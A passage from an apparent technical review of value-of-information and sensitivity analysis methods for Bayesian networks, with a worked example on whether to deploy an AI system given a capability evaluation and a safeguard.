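Dittmer and Jensen returned to exact values and asked which single observation to make next. Most software for these problems arranges a network as a junction tree, a tree of overlapping groups of variables, and passes results between the groups. Their method enlarges some of the tables in the tree so that the analyst can use a single model whether a variable is observed early, late or never. In the worst case, a variable with ten states makes the tree almost ten times larger.

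*Efficient Value of Information Computation* (Shachter, 2013, first presented in 1999) describes an algorithm that avoids most of that enlargement. The algorithm treats each possible state of the variable as observed in turn, recalculates only the groups between that variable and the root of the tree, and then adds up the results. The same procedure works for an imperfect observation if the analyst can say how likely that observation is under each state.

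"Myopic" in Dittmer and Jensen's title means considering only one observation at a time. A myopic search would have found most of the value in Howard's bidding problem, but it can miss all of the value when pieces of information are useful only together, as with two of the parameters in the running example.

### Learning a parameter

The methods above calculate the value of observing a node, such as whether the safeguard will fail in this deployment, but a reviewer more often doubts a number, such as the safeguard's failure rate g. Suppose g is 1/30 with probability 0.75 and 0.30 with probability 0.25, which averages to the best estimate of 0.10. The headline is 0.00132 at the lower rate, so the developer should deploy, and 0.00785 at the higher rate, so the developer should delay. The EVPPI of g is 200 × 0.25 × (0.00785 − 0.005) = 0.1425.

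The other parameters also need distributions. In the table below, each takes either the lowest or the highest value in its plausible range, with probabilities that make its average equal the best estimate.

| Parameter | Possible values | Headline at each value | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (capability present) | 0.05 or 0.50 | 0.00065 or 0.01026 | 0.252 |
| g (safeguard fails) | 1/30 or 0.30 | 0.00132 or 0.00785 | 0.1425 |
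| d (evaluation detects capability) | 0.95 or 0.50 | 0.00077 or 0.00686 | 0.133 |
| h (harm if safeguard fails) | 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.00145 or 0.00445 | 0 |
| r (harm if safeguard works) | 0.001 or 0.05 | 0.00255 or 0.00475 | 0 |
| a (false alarm) | 0.01 or 0.20 | 0.00284 or 0.00347 | 0 |

For a given range and average, putting all the probability at the two ends gives the highest possible EVPPI. (For g, using 0.02 instead of 1/30 as the lower value would give 0.163.) The zeros for h, r and a therefore don't depend on the shape of the distribution. No value in any of those three ranges changes the decision, so learning any one of these parameters alone is worth nothing.

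The top three are in the same order as in the tornado diagram with plausible ranges. That agreement isn't guaranteed, because learning a parameter can have no value even when its distribution is wide. One of the two assessors discussed earlier thought g equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. Even the higher rate leaves the headline just below the threshold, so the EVPPI for g is zero for that assessor, despite the ninefold difference between the rates.

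Learning h and r together has value even though learning either one alone has none. If they are independent, both are at their upper values with a probability of about 0.09, which makes the headline 0.00625. The EVPPI of the pair is about 0.023. Screening by tornado diagram missed this combination, and a myopic search would miss it too. Its EVPPI is small compared with the 0.252 for c, so missing it would matter little in this network.

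### Why a node and its parameter are different purchases

Learning whether the safeguard will fail is worth 0.40, and learning its failure rate is worth 0.1425. That the first value can't be lower than the second follows from a result by Poh and Horvitz. If the analyst adds the rate to the network as a parent of the safeguard, the rate affects harm only through whether the safeguard fails. Someone who already knew whether it would fail would have no use for the rate, at least for this deployment.

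Repeated laboratory attacks on the safeguard measure its failure rate. If failures are partly random, no amount of testing will reveal whether the safeguard will fail on a particular day, so no real study can reach the 0.40 limit. The system already either has the capability or lacks it, so a better evaluation of that system can get closer to the full 0.54.

The comparison also changes with the number of deployments. Suppose the developer has ten similar systems, each with a clean evaluation and the same type of safeguard, and must decide on all ten at once. Learning the failure rate is worth 1.425, because it improves all ten decisions. Learning whether one system's safeguard will fail is worth 0.40 for the decision on that system, plus the value of any evidence that outcome provides about the failure rate.

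In *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012, first presented in 2008) make a related distinction between changing a model's parameters and changing what the decision-maker observes before choosing. They compute the effects of both from a decision circuit, which represents the solution of an influence diagram as a series of additions, multiplications and choices of a maximum. One pass up the circuit finds the best strategy, and passes back down give the derivatives. From these they calculate how the result changes with each parameter and the value of observing each variable that the decision doesn't affect.

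### Estimating EVPPI

Two-valued parameters make the arithmetic easy, but real models have dozens of parameters with continuous distributions. Health economists have done much of the practical work on this problem, because health services must decide both whether to pay for a treatment and whether to fund more research on it first. They usually express each treatment's value as a net benefit, which is the health gained multiplied by what the health service will pay per unit of health, minus the treatment's cost.

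The direct method uses two nested loops of simulation. The outer loop draws a value for the parameter of interest. The inner loop holds that value fixed, draws the other parameters many times and averages the net benefit of each option. The analyst records the best average for each outer draw, takes the mean of these records and subtracts the expected value of the best choice without the information. A thousand outer draws with a thousand inner draws each require a million runs of the model, which would take more than eleven days at one second per run.

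Too few inner draws also bias the answer upwards. The EVPPI of r in the running example is exactly zero, but at r = 0.05 the headline is 0.00475, just below the threshold of 0.005. A noisy inner average will sometimes exceed the threshold, and the simulation will then record a change of decision that knowing r exactly would never justify. In 2016 Takashi Goda proposed removing this bias by adding a randomly truncated series of correction terms.

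A common alternative needs only one set of simulations, in which all the parameters vary together. The analyst fits a regression that predicts each option's net benefit from the parameter of interest. The fitted curve replaces the inner loop by estimating the average net benefit at each value of that parameter. The analyst then takes the best option at each point, averages the results and subtracts the value of the best single option. A straight line is enough for g, because the value of deploying changes linearly with it. Large groups of parameters require more flexible regressions, which can fit noise as if it were a real effect. The same approach can estimate EVSI if the analyst simulates a study's results and uses a summary of them, such as the number of failures, as the predictor.

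When a Bayesian network includes evidence, the analyst must weight each simulated set of parameters in proportion to the probability of that evidence under those parameters. Here, the clean result is evidence about c and d as well as the capability. In the table, the probability that c = 0.50 falls from one-third before the evaluation to 0.24 afterwards. An analyst who kept the original probabilities would calculate the EVPPI of c as 0.35 instead of 0.25.

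### Objections and replies

Critics can object that value of information replaces an argument about probabilities with one about values. The loss of 200 assigned to harm is a judgement, and a regulator, a developer and a member of the public could each choose a different figure. The best reply is to repeat the calculation for a range of losses, each of which implies a different decision threshold.

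| Loss from harm | Decision threshold | Capability (node) | Safeguard (node) | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Above a loss of about 339, the developer would delay without further information, so information is valuable because it could show that deployment is safe enough. The value of information varies greatly with the loss, but learning about the capability is always worth the most. People who disagree about how bad the harm would be could therefore still agree on what to investigate. The finding that learning r has zero value is less robust, since the value becomes positive once the loss exceeds about 211.

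The calculation also does not require putting a price on everything. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director choosing between an old drug and a new one with unpleasant side effects. The director can measure results in patients cured and allow for the side effects by asking how much higher the new drug's cure rate would have to be to justify the switch. Similarly, a developer or regulator who can state a threshold probability of harm has already fixed the ratio between the loss and the gain.

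All these figures assume that people care only about the average result. Poh and Horvitz define the value of information for a risk-averse person as the price at which buying it and doing without it are equally attractive. That price generally doesn't equal the difference between the expected utilities with and without the information. Shachter uses the difference after conversion to money, but notes that even this is technically an approximation.

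The list of options is also open to dispute. Raiffa and Schlaifer accept that the decision-maker draws it up by intuition before any formal analysis. If the developer could also make a restricted release, with half the gain and a tenth of the risk, that option would have an expected value of 0.441 after the clean evaluation, which is better than full deployment. Learning about the capability would then be worth 0.51 instead of 0.54. A reviewer should check whether the analyst has left out an obvious compromise, because omitting one can make research look more valuable than it is.

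These formulas also assume that information is free and flawless, but real studies cost money and make errors. EVSI accounts for the errors, and subtracting the cost of the study from it gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling. Suppose the developer could commission a second evaluation with the same error rates as the first. It would be worth about 0.38 if its errors were independent of the first one's, more than the 0.328 that the first was worth beforehand, but nothing if it repeated the first one's mistakes exactly. The value of a second evaluation therefore depends mostly on how independent its errors are, which has to be judged because its published error rates don't measure it.

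The cost of testing the safeguard limits how many trials are worth running. With the two possible values of g used above, a single trial is worth 0.024. Ten trials are worth 0.098, more than two-thirds of the EVPPI, and the developer should delay if the safeguard fails in two or more of them. If each trial costs 0.005, ten trials have a net gain of 0.048. Raiffa and Schlaifer also give an upper limit on the number of trials. Their total cost shouldn't exceed the EVPPI of 0.1425, so the limit is 28. Once the analyst knows the value of ten trials, the cost of any more shouldn't exceed the remaining 0.044. That allows at most eight more, which lowers the limit to 18.

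A harder problem is that the method can't correct for overconfidence. With the uniform 10% ranges from the earlier tornado diagram, the EVPPI of every individual parameter would have been zero. Further research would not have seemed worthwhile, because the analyst had underestimated what it could find. Before accepting a low value of information, a reviewer should ask where the ranges came from.

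Many risk reports don't name a decision, so the value of information is undefined for them. Analysts sometimes rank inputs instead by how much learning each one would reduce entropy, a measure of how spread out a variable's probabilities are. Ezawa objects that entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on how much each one matters. It can therefore give a high rank to an observation that would leave every sensible decision unchanged. An author who doesn't want to choose a decision for readers could publish the value of information at several possible thresholds, as in the table above, and let readers find the row closest to their own threshold.

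## One parameter at a time: sensitivity functions, 1993 to 2002

A tornado bar shows the headline at the two ends of a parameter's range but not the values in between. In the 1990s, Bayesian network researchers first derived the slope of the headline at the parameter's best estimate, then an exact formula for the whole curve, called the sensitivity function.

### Slopes

An expert who fills in a network's tables often disagrees with its answers on test cases, and must then decide which of several hundred numbers to reconsider. Laskey (1993), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks*, calculated the partial derivative of the output with respect to each parameter and proposed using it as a guide. This derivative is the rate at which the output changes when only that parameter changes. Its absolute size at the parameter's current value is called the sensitivity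 value.

Her example is a small teaching network whose output is the probability of tuberculosis in a patient who is short of breath and has visited Asia. The steepest slope, about 1.6, is for the probability of tuberculosis among people who have visited Asia. The next steepest, for the table on shortness of breath, is only 0.088. The slope is zero for the table of X-ray results, because the patient has not had an X-ray, and for the probability of having visited Asia, because the visit is already known.

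Laskey's method runs the network twice, once with the evidence alone and once with the outcome added as a finding, and compares the results. In the running example, r is the probability of harm when the capability is present and the safeguard works, and it equals 0.01. After a clean evaluation, that combination accounts for 15.25% of the probability of harm. Dividing this share by r gives 0.1525/0.01 = 15.25, and multiplying by the headline probability of 0.00295 gives a slope of 0.045. For a parameter that also affects the probability of the evidence, such as the detection rate d, the formula subtracts a second term.

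With slopes, the expert doesn't have to supply a plausible range for every parameter. But as Laskey points out, slopes describe only small changes. She suggests using them to find the parameters with a potentially high impact and then asking for ranges for those alone. This saves work, but it can miss a parameter with a gentle slope and a very wide range.

### Why every curve has the same form

Castillo, Gutiérrez and Hadi showed in 1996 that the output is exactly a ratio of two linear functions of any single parameter. *Practicable Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Coupé and van der Gaag, 1998) used this property to reduce the number of calculations.

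The derivation starts from the rule that the probability of any complete combination of states is the product of one entry from each table. Let x be one of those entries. Each product contains x once, or contains another entry from the same distribution, such as 1 − x, or doesn't involve x at all. No product contains x squared. The probability of harm together with a clean result is a sum of such products, so it has the form αx + β, where α and β depend only on the other parameters. The probability of a clean result is also a sum of such products, so it has the form γx + δ. The headline is the first probability divided by the second:

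f(x) = (αx + β) / (γx + δ)

This curve is part of a hyperbola unless γ is zero, which happens when x has no effect on the probability of the evidence. The curve is then a straight line. Coupé and van der Gaag show that an analyst can often see this from the graph, because the function is linear whenever the evidence includes neither the node that x belongs to nor any of its descendants. In the running example, the only evidence is the evaluation. The safeguard and harm have no arcs leading to it, so the functions for g, h and r are straight lines. The functions for c, d and a are hyperbolas. Before the evaluation there is no evidence, so all the functions are straight lines.

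The evidence also determines which parameters the analyst can leave out. Coupé and van der Gaag illustrate this with ALARM, a 37-node network for monitoring patients, using the probability that the heart's left ventricle fails as the output. With no observations, the tables of only two nodes can affect this probability. With five observations, the number rises to 17, and a sixth reduces it to ten. A list of influential parameters is therefore valid only for the evidence the analyst used.

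### Rescaling the rest of a distribution

The derivation assumes that the other entries in a distribution change with x, because the entries must sum to one. A variable with two states allows only one such change, but with three or more states the analyst has to choose how the other entries change. The usual choice is proportional covariation, which keeps the ratios among them constant. When x changes from its original value x₀, every other entry is multiplied by (1 − x)/(1 − x₀). For example, if the entries are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first rises to 0.8, the other two fall to 0.15 and 0.05.

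The main argument for proportional covariation is that it disturbs the network least. Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche, computer scientists at UCLA, measured the disturbance as a distance. They calculated the ratio of new to old probability for every combination of states, then subtracted the logarithm of the smallest ratio from the logarithm of the largest. In the example, the distance is 0.98 under proportional covariation, but would be 1.39 if the remaining 0.2 were split equally between the other two states. According to *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019), the proof that proportional covariation minimises this distance originally covered changes to one parameter, and later work extended it to changes throughout a single table.

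The smallest change to a distribution isn't always the most believable one. Suppose the capability in the running example had three states, absent, partial and full, with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Raising "full" to 0.10 and rescaling the others proportionally would lower "partial" to about 0.14, but a reviewer who thinks the system is more capable than the developer claims would probably want to raise both. *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (2015) compares several schemes and finds that proportional and equal rescaling give similar results in its example, while a scheme that preserves the order of the entries gives a very different curve. An analyst whose nodes have more than two states should therefore state which scheme they used.

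### Every function from three passes

Varying each parameter step by step is slow. Utrecht University's *Bringing Bayesian Networks into Practice*, a set of course slides, estimates that plotting ten points per curve for a medium-sized classical swine fever network would take about 20,000 runs. The formula reduces this, but each parameter still needs two runs to fix a straight line or three to fix a hyperbola.

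Kjærulff and van der Gaag's method needs the same number of passes through the network however many parameters there are. It works on the network's junction tree, where each node appears together with all its parents in at least one group of variables. Once the analyst has entered the evidence and passed results inward to one group and back out to the rest, each group holds the joint probabilities of its own variables and the evidence. Sums within the groups then give the constants γ and δ for every parameter. A second outward pass, with the outcome entered as well, gives α and β.

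The detection rate d illustrates the calculation. After the first two passes, the group containing capability and evaluation holds 0.04 for "present and clean" and 0.76 for "absent and clean". The 0.04 includes the miss rate, 1 − d = 0.20, as a factor. Dividing by it gives 0.20, the contribution of everything else, so P(clean) = 0.20(1 − d) + 0.76 = 0.96 − 0.2d. When harm is also entered, the two values become 0.00236 and 0. Dividing 0.00236 by 0.20 gives 0.0118, so P(harm and clean) = 0.0118(1 − d). The headline is P(harm and clean) divided by P(clean), or 0.0118(1 − d)/(0.96 − 0.2d).

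One inward and two outward passes produce every sensitivity function for a given output. In part of MUNIN, a medical network, Kjærulff and van der Gaag counted an average of 16,313 parameters that could affect the output, though they think that number is somewhat too high. The earlier method, at three runs per parameter, would have needed almost 49,000 runs.

### The six functions in the running example

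| Parameter | Headline as a function of it | Slope at best estimate | Proportional sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| r (harm if safeguard works) | 0.0025 + 0.045r | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| g (safeguard fails) | 0.0005 + 0.0245g | 0.0245 | 0.83 |
| c (capability present) | 0.0118c / (0.95 − 0.75c) | 0.0175 | 1.19 |
| d (evaluation detects capability) | 0.0118(1 − d) / (0.96 − 0.2d) | −0.0140 | −3.80 |
| h (harm if safeguard fails) | 0.00045 + 0.005h | 0.005 | 0.85 |
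| a (false alarm) | 0.00236 / (0.84 − 0.8a) | 0.003 | 0.05 |

The parameter r has the steepest slope but only the fifth-widest bar in the tornado diagram. For a straight line, the width of the bar is the slope multiplied by the width of the plausible range. The slope for r is 0.045 and its range is only 0.049 wide, which gives a bar of 0.0022. The slope for g is about half as steep, but its range is 0.28 wide, which gives a bar of 0.0069. Someone who followed Laskey's suggestion and asked for ranges only for the two parameters with the steepest slopes would have chosen r and g and missed c, which has the widest bar.

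The slope of a hyperbola also changes along the curve. If we extend the slope for c in a straight line to c = 0.50, the top of its range, we get a headline of 0.0082. The true value is higher, 0.0103, because the curve steepens as the capability becomes more likely.

The last column of the table shows the percentage change in the headline for a 1% change in the parameter, which economists call an elasticity. It is the slope multiplied by the parameter and divided by the headline. For g it equals the Fussell-Vesely importance of the safeguard, 0.83, because the headline is a linear function of g, so both measure the share of the risk that would disappear if g were zero.

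The parameter d has by far the highest proportional sensitivity, 3.8. However, this measure depends on which of two complementary probabilities the modeller recorded, as does the tornado diagram with uniform 10% changes, which put d first for the same reason. For the miss rate, 1 − d, the slope has the same size, 0.0140, but the proportional sensitivity is only 0.0140 × 0.20/0.00295 = 0.95, below that of c. An ordinary slope avoids this problem because switching to the complementary probability changes only its sign, but it gives a change of 0.01 the same weight whether the parameter is 0.01 or 0.50.

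### Five thousand functions for one cancer network

Once the functions could be computed quickly, analysts had too many to read. In *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, van der Gaag and Renooij (2001) studied a network for staging cancer of the oesophagus that they had built with two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The network has 42 variables and 932 parameters. Its output is the cancer's stage, which has six possible values.

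Without any evidence, 206 parameters could affect the output. With one function per parameter for each of the six stages, there were 1,236 functions. Van der Gaag and Renooij then repeated the analysis for 156 real patients, each with between 6 and 21 findings. The influential parameters differed from patient to patient, and a single patient's analysis had as many as 826 of them, or close to 5,000 functions.

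Their first filter keeps any parameter with a sensitivity value above 1, meaning the output changes by more than the parameter does. The steepest example they show, with a slope of 6.97, is for the probability that a chest X-ray wrongly shows secondary tumours in the lungs.

This filter can miss parameters that sit near a bend in the curve. One example is the probability, put at 0.07, that an ultrasound scan of the neck shows secondary tumours in a patient who has none there. The slope at 0.07 is only 0.53, but at 0.02 it would be 4.74. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore also keep any parameter close to the "shoulder" of its hyperbola, the point where the slope has an absolute value of 1. In this example the shoulder is at 0.05.

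Both filters are about probabilities, but a doctor usually acts on the most likely stage. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore define the admissible deviation as how far a parameter can move down or up before the most likely value of the output changes. They find it from the points where the functions for different stages cross.

The slope is often a poor guide to how far a parameter can change before the most likely stage changes. For one patient, the probability of a false positive on a CT scan had a slope of 2.07, but it had to rise from 0.02 to 0.17 before the most likely stage changed. For another, a parameter with a value of 0.20 had slopes no steeper than 0.35, yet lowering it to 0.10 changed the most likely stage. The most delicate case was the 0.05 probability that a CT scan wrongly shows the tumour growing into the central part of the chest. Lowering it by 0.002 changed the most likely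 stage and might have changed the treatment.

### Which parameters can reverse the decision

As they stand, none of these filters would select any parameter in the running example. The steepest slope is 0.045, far below 1. Two of the three hyperbolas don't reach their shoulders at any possible value of the parameter, and the third, for a, does so only at 0.996. The most likely outcome is always no harm, because changing a single parameter can't raise the probability of harm above 0.059. A report on a rare catastrophe could truthfully state that its network had passed all three tests, even though a plausible change to one number would reverse the decision.

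The cut-off of 1 was still in use in 2017, when *Constrained Bayesian Networks* treated a sensitivity value below 1 as evidence of a robust result in a network about detecting tampering. That cut-off is far too lenient for a headline risk estimate of three in a thousand, though it may be reasonable for probabilities in the middle of the scale.

The admissible deviation becomes useful again when there is a decision threshold. Coupé (2000), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks*, describes the medical case, where the treatment threshold is the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. Her thesis includes a chapter, written with van der Gaag, on sensitivity analysis for such decisions. The analyst looks for the point where the sensitivity function crosses the threshold.

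In the running example, the threshold is 0.005. For the safeguard, 0.0005 + 0.0245g = 0.005 gives g = 0.184. The same calculation shows that the developer should delay if c exceeds 0.305 or if d falls below 0.648. All three values lie inside the parameters' plausible ranges. The other three parameters would change the decision only if h exceeded 0.91, r exceeded 0.056 or a exceeded 0.46, and their plausible ranges end at 0.80, 0.05 and 0.20.

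These crossing points are easier to argue about than bars. A reviewer only has to say whether the detection rate could be below 65%, not give a best estimate of it. The developer can publish the crossing points without defending any particular range, and readers can compare them with their own views.

The analyst still has to compare the distance to a crossing point with the parameter's plausible range. In the example, r has the smallest distance and would have to rise by only 0.046, but that is more than a fivefold increase, which the analyst considers implausible. Expressing the distance as a percentage doesn't remove the need for a range. Both g and h would have to rise by a little over 80%, which is inside the plausible range for g but outside it for h.

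### A limit that holds for any network

Chan and Darwiche (2011, first published in 2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, asked how much a parameter could affect an output if nothing else about the network were known. Their result uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. If a parameter x of a two-state node changes to x′, and the output p changes to p′ as a result, then:

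|ln odds(p′) − ln odds(p)| ≤ |ln odds(x′) − ln odds(x)|

Chan and Darwiche prove that in any network, the slope of the output probability p as a function of the parameter x is never steeper than p(1 − p)/(x(1 − x)). Adding up this limit over the whole change in x shows that the log-odds of the output can't change by more than the log-odds of the parameter, so the odds of the output can't change by a larger factor than the odds of the parameter. The same limit applies to nodes with more than two states if the analyst uses proportional covariation.

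The limit on the slope explains why a cut-off of 1 fails for rare events. With a headline of 0.00295, a slope can exceed 1 only if the parameter is within 0.00295 of 0 or 1. The limit also implies that, for small changes, a parameter of 0.5 or less has a proportional sensitivity of at most 2. The detection rate's proportional sensitivity of 3.8 is higher only because its value, 0.80, is above 0.5. An analyst who always records the smaller of two complementary probabilities will never report a proportional sensitivity above 2 for small changes.

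Raising the headline estimate from 0.00295 to the threshold of 0.005 requires multiplying its odds by 1.70. Changing a single parameter can do this only if that parameter's own odds change by at least the same factor. The table compares this minimum change with the exact parameter values at which the estimate reaches the threshold.

| Parameter | Best estimate | No change of decision before | Decision actually changes at | Change in odds needed |
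|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.20 | 0.298 | 0.305 | 1.8 times |
| g | 0.10 | 0.159 | 0.184 | 2.0 times |
| d | 0.80 | 0.702 | 0.648 | 2.2 times |
| r | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 5.8 times |
| h | 0.50 | 0.629 | 0.91 | 10 times |
| a | 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.46 | 16 times |

A reviewer could calculate the third column from the headline, the threshold and the best estimates, without access to the model. The column is almost exact for parameter c, because the odds of the capability after a clean result are a fixed multiple of the odds before it. It is very conservative for parameter a, and a reviewer who relied on it would spend time on a parameter that hardly matters.

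Ranking the parameters by the change in odds needed puts c, g and d at the top, in the same order as the tornado diagram and the value of learning each parameter. This ranking does not use the plausible ranges, so the agreement is partly luck. In this example, the odds at the unfavourable end of every range happen to be about four or five times the odds at the best estimate. If the analyst had been much surer of c than of g, the rankings could have differed.

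Moving a parameter from 0.500 to 0.501 changes its odds by 0.4%, but moving it from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles them. By this result, the second change could double a small headline risk estimate. Experts who estimate rare events should therefore focus mainly on getting the order of magnitude right, because the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 can matter far more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

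Chan and Darwiche began this work after surprising results from SamIam, their program for calculating exactly which parameter changes would produce a desired output. The change in odds then helps an expert choose among them. In one of their examples, a network about a building's fire alarm gives a 25% probability of fire when there is smoke but no report of people leaving. An expert who thinks the probability should be at least 50% gets five suggestions. One is to raise the prior probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.03, and another is to raise the prior probability that someone has tampered with the alarm from 0.02 to 0.80. The first is a much smaller correction, because it triples the prior odds of fire, while the second multiplies the prior odds of tampering by almost 200. Their later paper, *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012), extends the search to several parameters at once.

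### The dispute over robustness

By the mid-1990s, some researchers thought that precise probabilities hardly mattered. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013, first presented in 1996) reported experiments on three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes. Henrion and colleagues added random noise to the log-odds of the parameters and measured the average probability that each network gave to the correct diagnosis.

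Henrion and colleagues tested three levels of noise. Even at the lowest, a typical error changed a parameter's odds by a factor of ten, enough to turn a probability of 0.80 into 0.29 or 0.98. After more than 290,000 runs, they found only modest losses in performance. They concluded that identifying the right diseases, findings and relationships is much more important than quantifying them precisely.

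They also offered two explanations, both of which limit what the experiments can prove. One is that averaging hides errors in opposite directions. Suppose a disease is present in 70% of patients with certain findings. System A always gives a probability of 0.7, while System B gives 1.0 or 0.4 at random, each half the time. Both systems score 0.58 on average (the paper gives 0.56, an arithmetic error).

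But the two systems would lead to different treatment. A doctor who treats anyone whose probability of disease is above 0.5 would treat every patient under system A, but would leave half of them untreated under system B for no good reason. Henrion and colleagues argue that decisions should be at least as robust as diagnoses, and their own example is evidence against that. They acknowledge that their score can reward overconfidence. A system that gave all these patients a probability of 1.0 would score 0.70.

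Kjærulff and van der Gaag similarly object that an average conceals how much the probability of the true diagnosis varies, which is where errors in the parameters show up. They argue that the experiments therefore don't support any conclusion about sensitivity. They also cite a 1999 study by Coupé and colleagues that found high sensitivities using data from real patients, whereas Henrion and colleagues used test cases that came from the network itself.

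The second explanation is that many of the correct answers were close to 0 or 1, where noise makes little absolute difference. Chan and Darwiche's limit on the slope supports this, since p(1 − p) is small at both ends of the scale. It also predicts that networks will be fragile when the output is in the middle of the scale and a parameter is close to 0 or 1. In their example from the same fire-alarm network, this time with a report of people leaving and no smoke, the probability of tampering is 0.50. Lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 raises the probability of tampering to 0.65.

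Van der Gaag and Renooij say that their findings on the cancer network contradict the earlier claims, and suggest that sensitivity varies from one application to another, which seems the fairest reading. A highly sensitive network can still be accurate if its builders set the sensitive parameters well. According to Utrecht University, the cancer network's most likely stage matched the doctors' assessment for 133 of the 156 patients, or 85%.

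The robustness results give only weak support to a risk estimate. Henrion and colleagues warn that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive than those used for diagnosis, and a risk model is mostly predictive. A very small headline probability will also look robust in absolute terms, whatever its inputs are. In the running example, moving g from 0.10 to 0.30 adds less than half a percentage point to the probability of harm, but more than doubles the risk and reverses the decision.

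A parameter's importance depends on the query, even within one network. After a clean evaluation, the false-alarm rate a is the least important parameter by every measure so far. If the evaluation had instead flagged the capability, the probability that it was present would be 0.80, with a slope of −3.2 with respect to a. Doubling the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.10 would lower that probability to 0.67. The developer should delay at either rate, since the probability of harm would still be about 0.04, eight times the threshold.

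## Sensitivity to evidence, 1990s to 2008

The parameter rankings so far all assumed a clean evaluation, but an analyst can also study how the findings themselves affect the headline estimate. Before anyone runs a test, a developer may want to know how far its result could move the estimate, and once the results are in, a reviewer may want to know how much the estimate depends on each of them.

Sources use similar names for different analyses. Norsys's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a help page for the Bayesian network program Netica, uses "sensitivity to findings" for measures of how much one node could reveal about another. The textbook passage *Sensitivity analyses* uses the same phrase for the support that an item of information gives to one hypothesis over another, and lists "evidence sensitivity analysis" as a synonym. Renooij and van der Gaag (2008), in *Evidence and Scenario Sensitivities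 in Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, use "evidence sensitivity" for the effect of parameter errors when the findings stay fixed. To interpret a table headed "sensitivity", a reviewer therefore first needs to know what the analyst varied.

### How far a possible finding could move the headline

Netica's two main measures are mutual information and variance reduction. Mutual information is based on entropy, which for a variable Y is:

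H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

For a variable with two states, entropy is zero when one state is certain and reaches its maximum of one bit when both are equally likely. The mutual information between X and Y is the average fall in the entropy of Y when someone learns X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − Σ P(x) H(Y | x)

Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent. In the lecture slides *Analyses in Bayesian Networks*, Kjærulff (2005) presents it as a way to choose the next observation when nobody has assigned values to the outcomes.

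Variance reduction requires a numerical value for each state. If Y is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. The share of that variance due to X is Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y), which measures how much the probability of harm would vary across the possible values of X. *Statistical Details*, a manual page for the statistics program JMP, uses the same ratio to rank a model's inputs. The Norsys page recommends variance reduction for nodes with numerical values and mutual information for the rest.

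In the running example, the probability of harm before the evaluation is 0.0118, so the variance is 0.0118 × 0.9882 = 0.01166. The probability of harm is 0.10 if the safeguard fails and 0.002 if it works, a difference of 0.098. The safeguard fails one time in ten, so learning its state would remove 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.098² = 0.00086 of the variance, or 7.4%. The table gives the same calculation for the other nodes and shows the mutual information as a share of the entropy of harm.

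| Evidence so far | Measure | Safeguard | Capability | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance removed | 7.4% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| None | Entropy removed | 29% | 30% | 16% |
| Clean evaluation | Variance removed | 1.8% | 5.6% | already known |
| Clean evaluation | Entropy removed | 23% | 44% | already known |
| Flagged evaluation | Variance removed | 31% | 1.2% | already known |
| Flagged evaluation | Entropy removed | 43% | 5.7% | already known |

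Measured by variance, the safeguard is the most informative node before the evaluation, but the capability is more informative after a clean result. The clean result cuts the safeguard's Birnbaum importance to a quarter of its previous value, while the difference in risk between the capability being present and absent stays at 0.059. If the evaluation had flagged the capability, the safeguard would have been by far the more informative node, because most of the remaining uncertainty would have been about whether the safeguard would hold.

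Before the evaluation, variance reduction ranks the safeguard first, while mutual information already puts the capability slightly ahead. Variance depends on squared differences, so it mostly reflects the answers that raise the risk a lot, and a failed safeguard raises it more than a present capability does. Entropy gives more weight to an answer that reduces a small risk to zero. The possibility of finding the capability absent accounts for about half of the capability's mutual information but only a fifth of its variance reduction. The reversal in the variance ranking therefore depends partly on the choice of measure, and an analyst who reports only one measure should name it.

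Neither measure takes the decision into account. Before the evaluation, the developer would delay, and learning about the capability is worth 0.8, compared with 0.54 for the safeguard, but the variance ranking puts the safeguard first. A test can also be valuable even if it removes little of the variance. Suppose that after the clean evaluation the developer considers a red-team test, in which people try to draw out the dangerous capability. The test detects the capability with probability 0.60 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.10, and its errors are independent of the evaluation's errors given the state of the capability. Its result would remove only 0.6% of the variance of harm, because harm is so rare that most of its variance is chance that no test can remove. Yet the test is worth 0.229, more than half of the 0.41 that the developer expects from deploying.

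Ranking nodes one at a time also misses the effect of learning several together. Before the evaluation, the shares of variance removed by learning the safeguard's state alone and the capability's state alone add up to 12%. Learning both removes 42%, because most harm occurs when the capability is present and the safeguard has failed.

Kjærulff gives a stronger example, in which Mr Holmes finds his lawn wet and wonders whether it rained or he left the sprinkler on. The wet lawn raises the probability that he left the sprinkler on from 0.1 to 0.51. Finding that two neighbours' lawns are dry, with no information about his own, would leave the probability at 0.1. All three findings together raise it to 0.9999. An analyst who tested the findings one at a time would have discarded the neighbours' lawns as irrelevant.

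### How much the headline depends on existing findings

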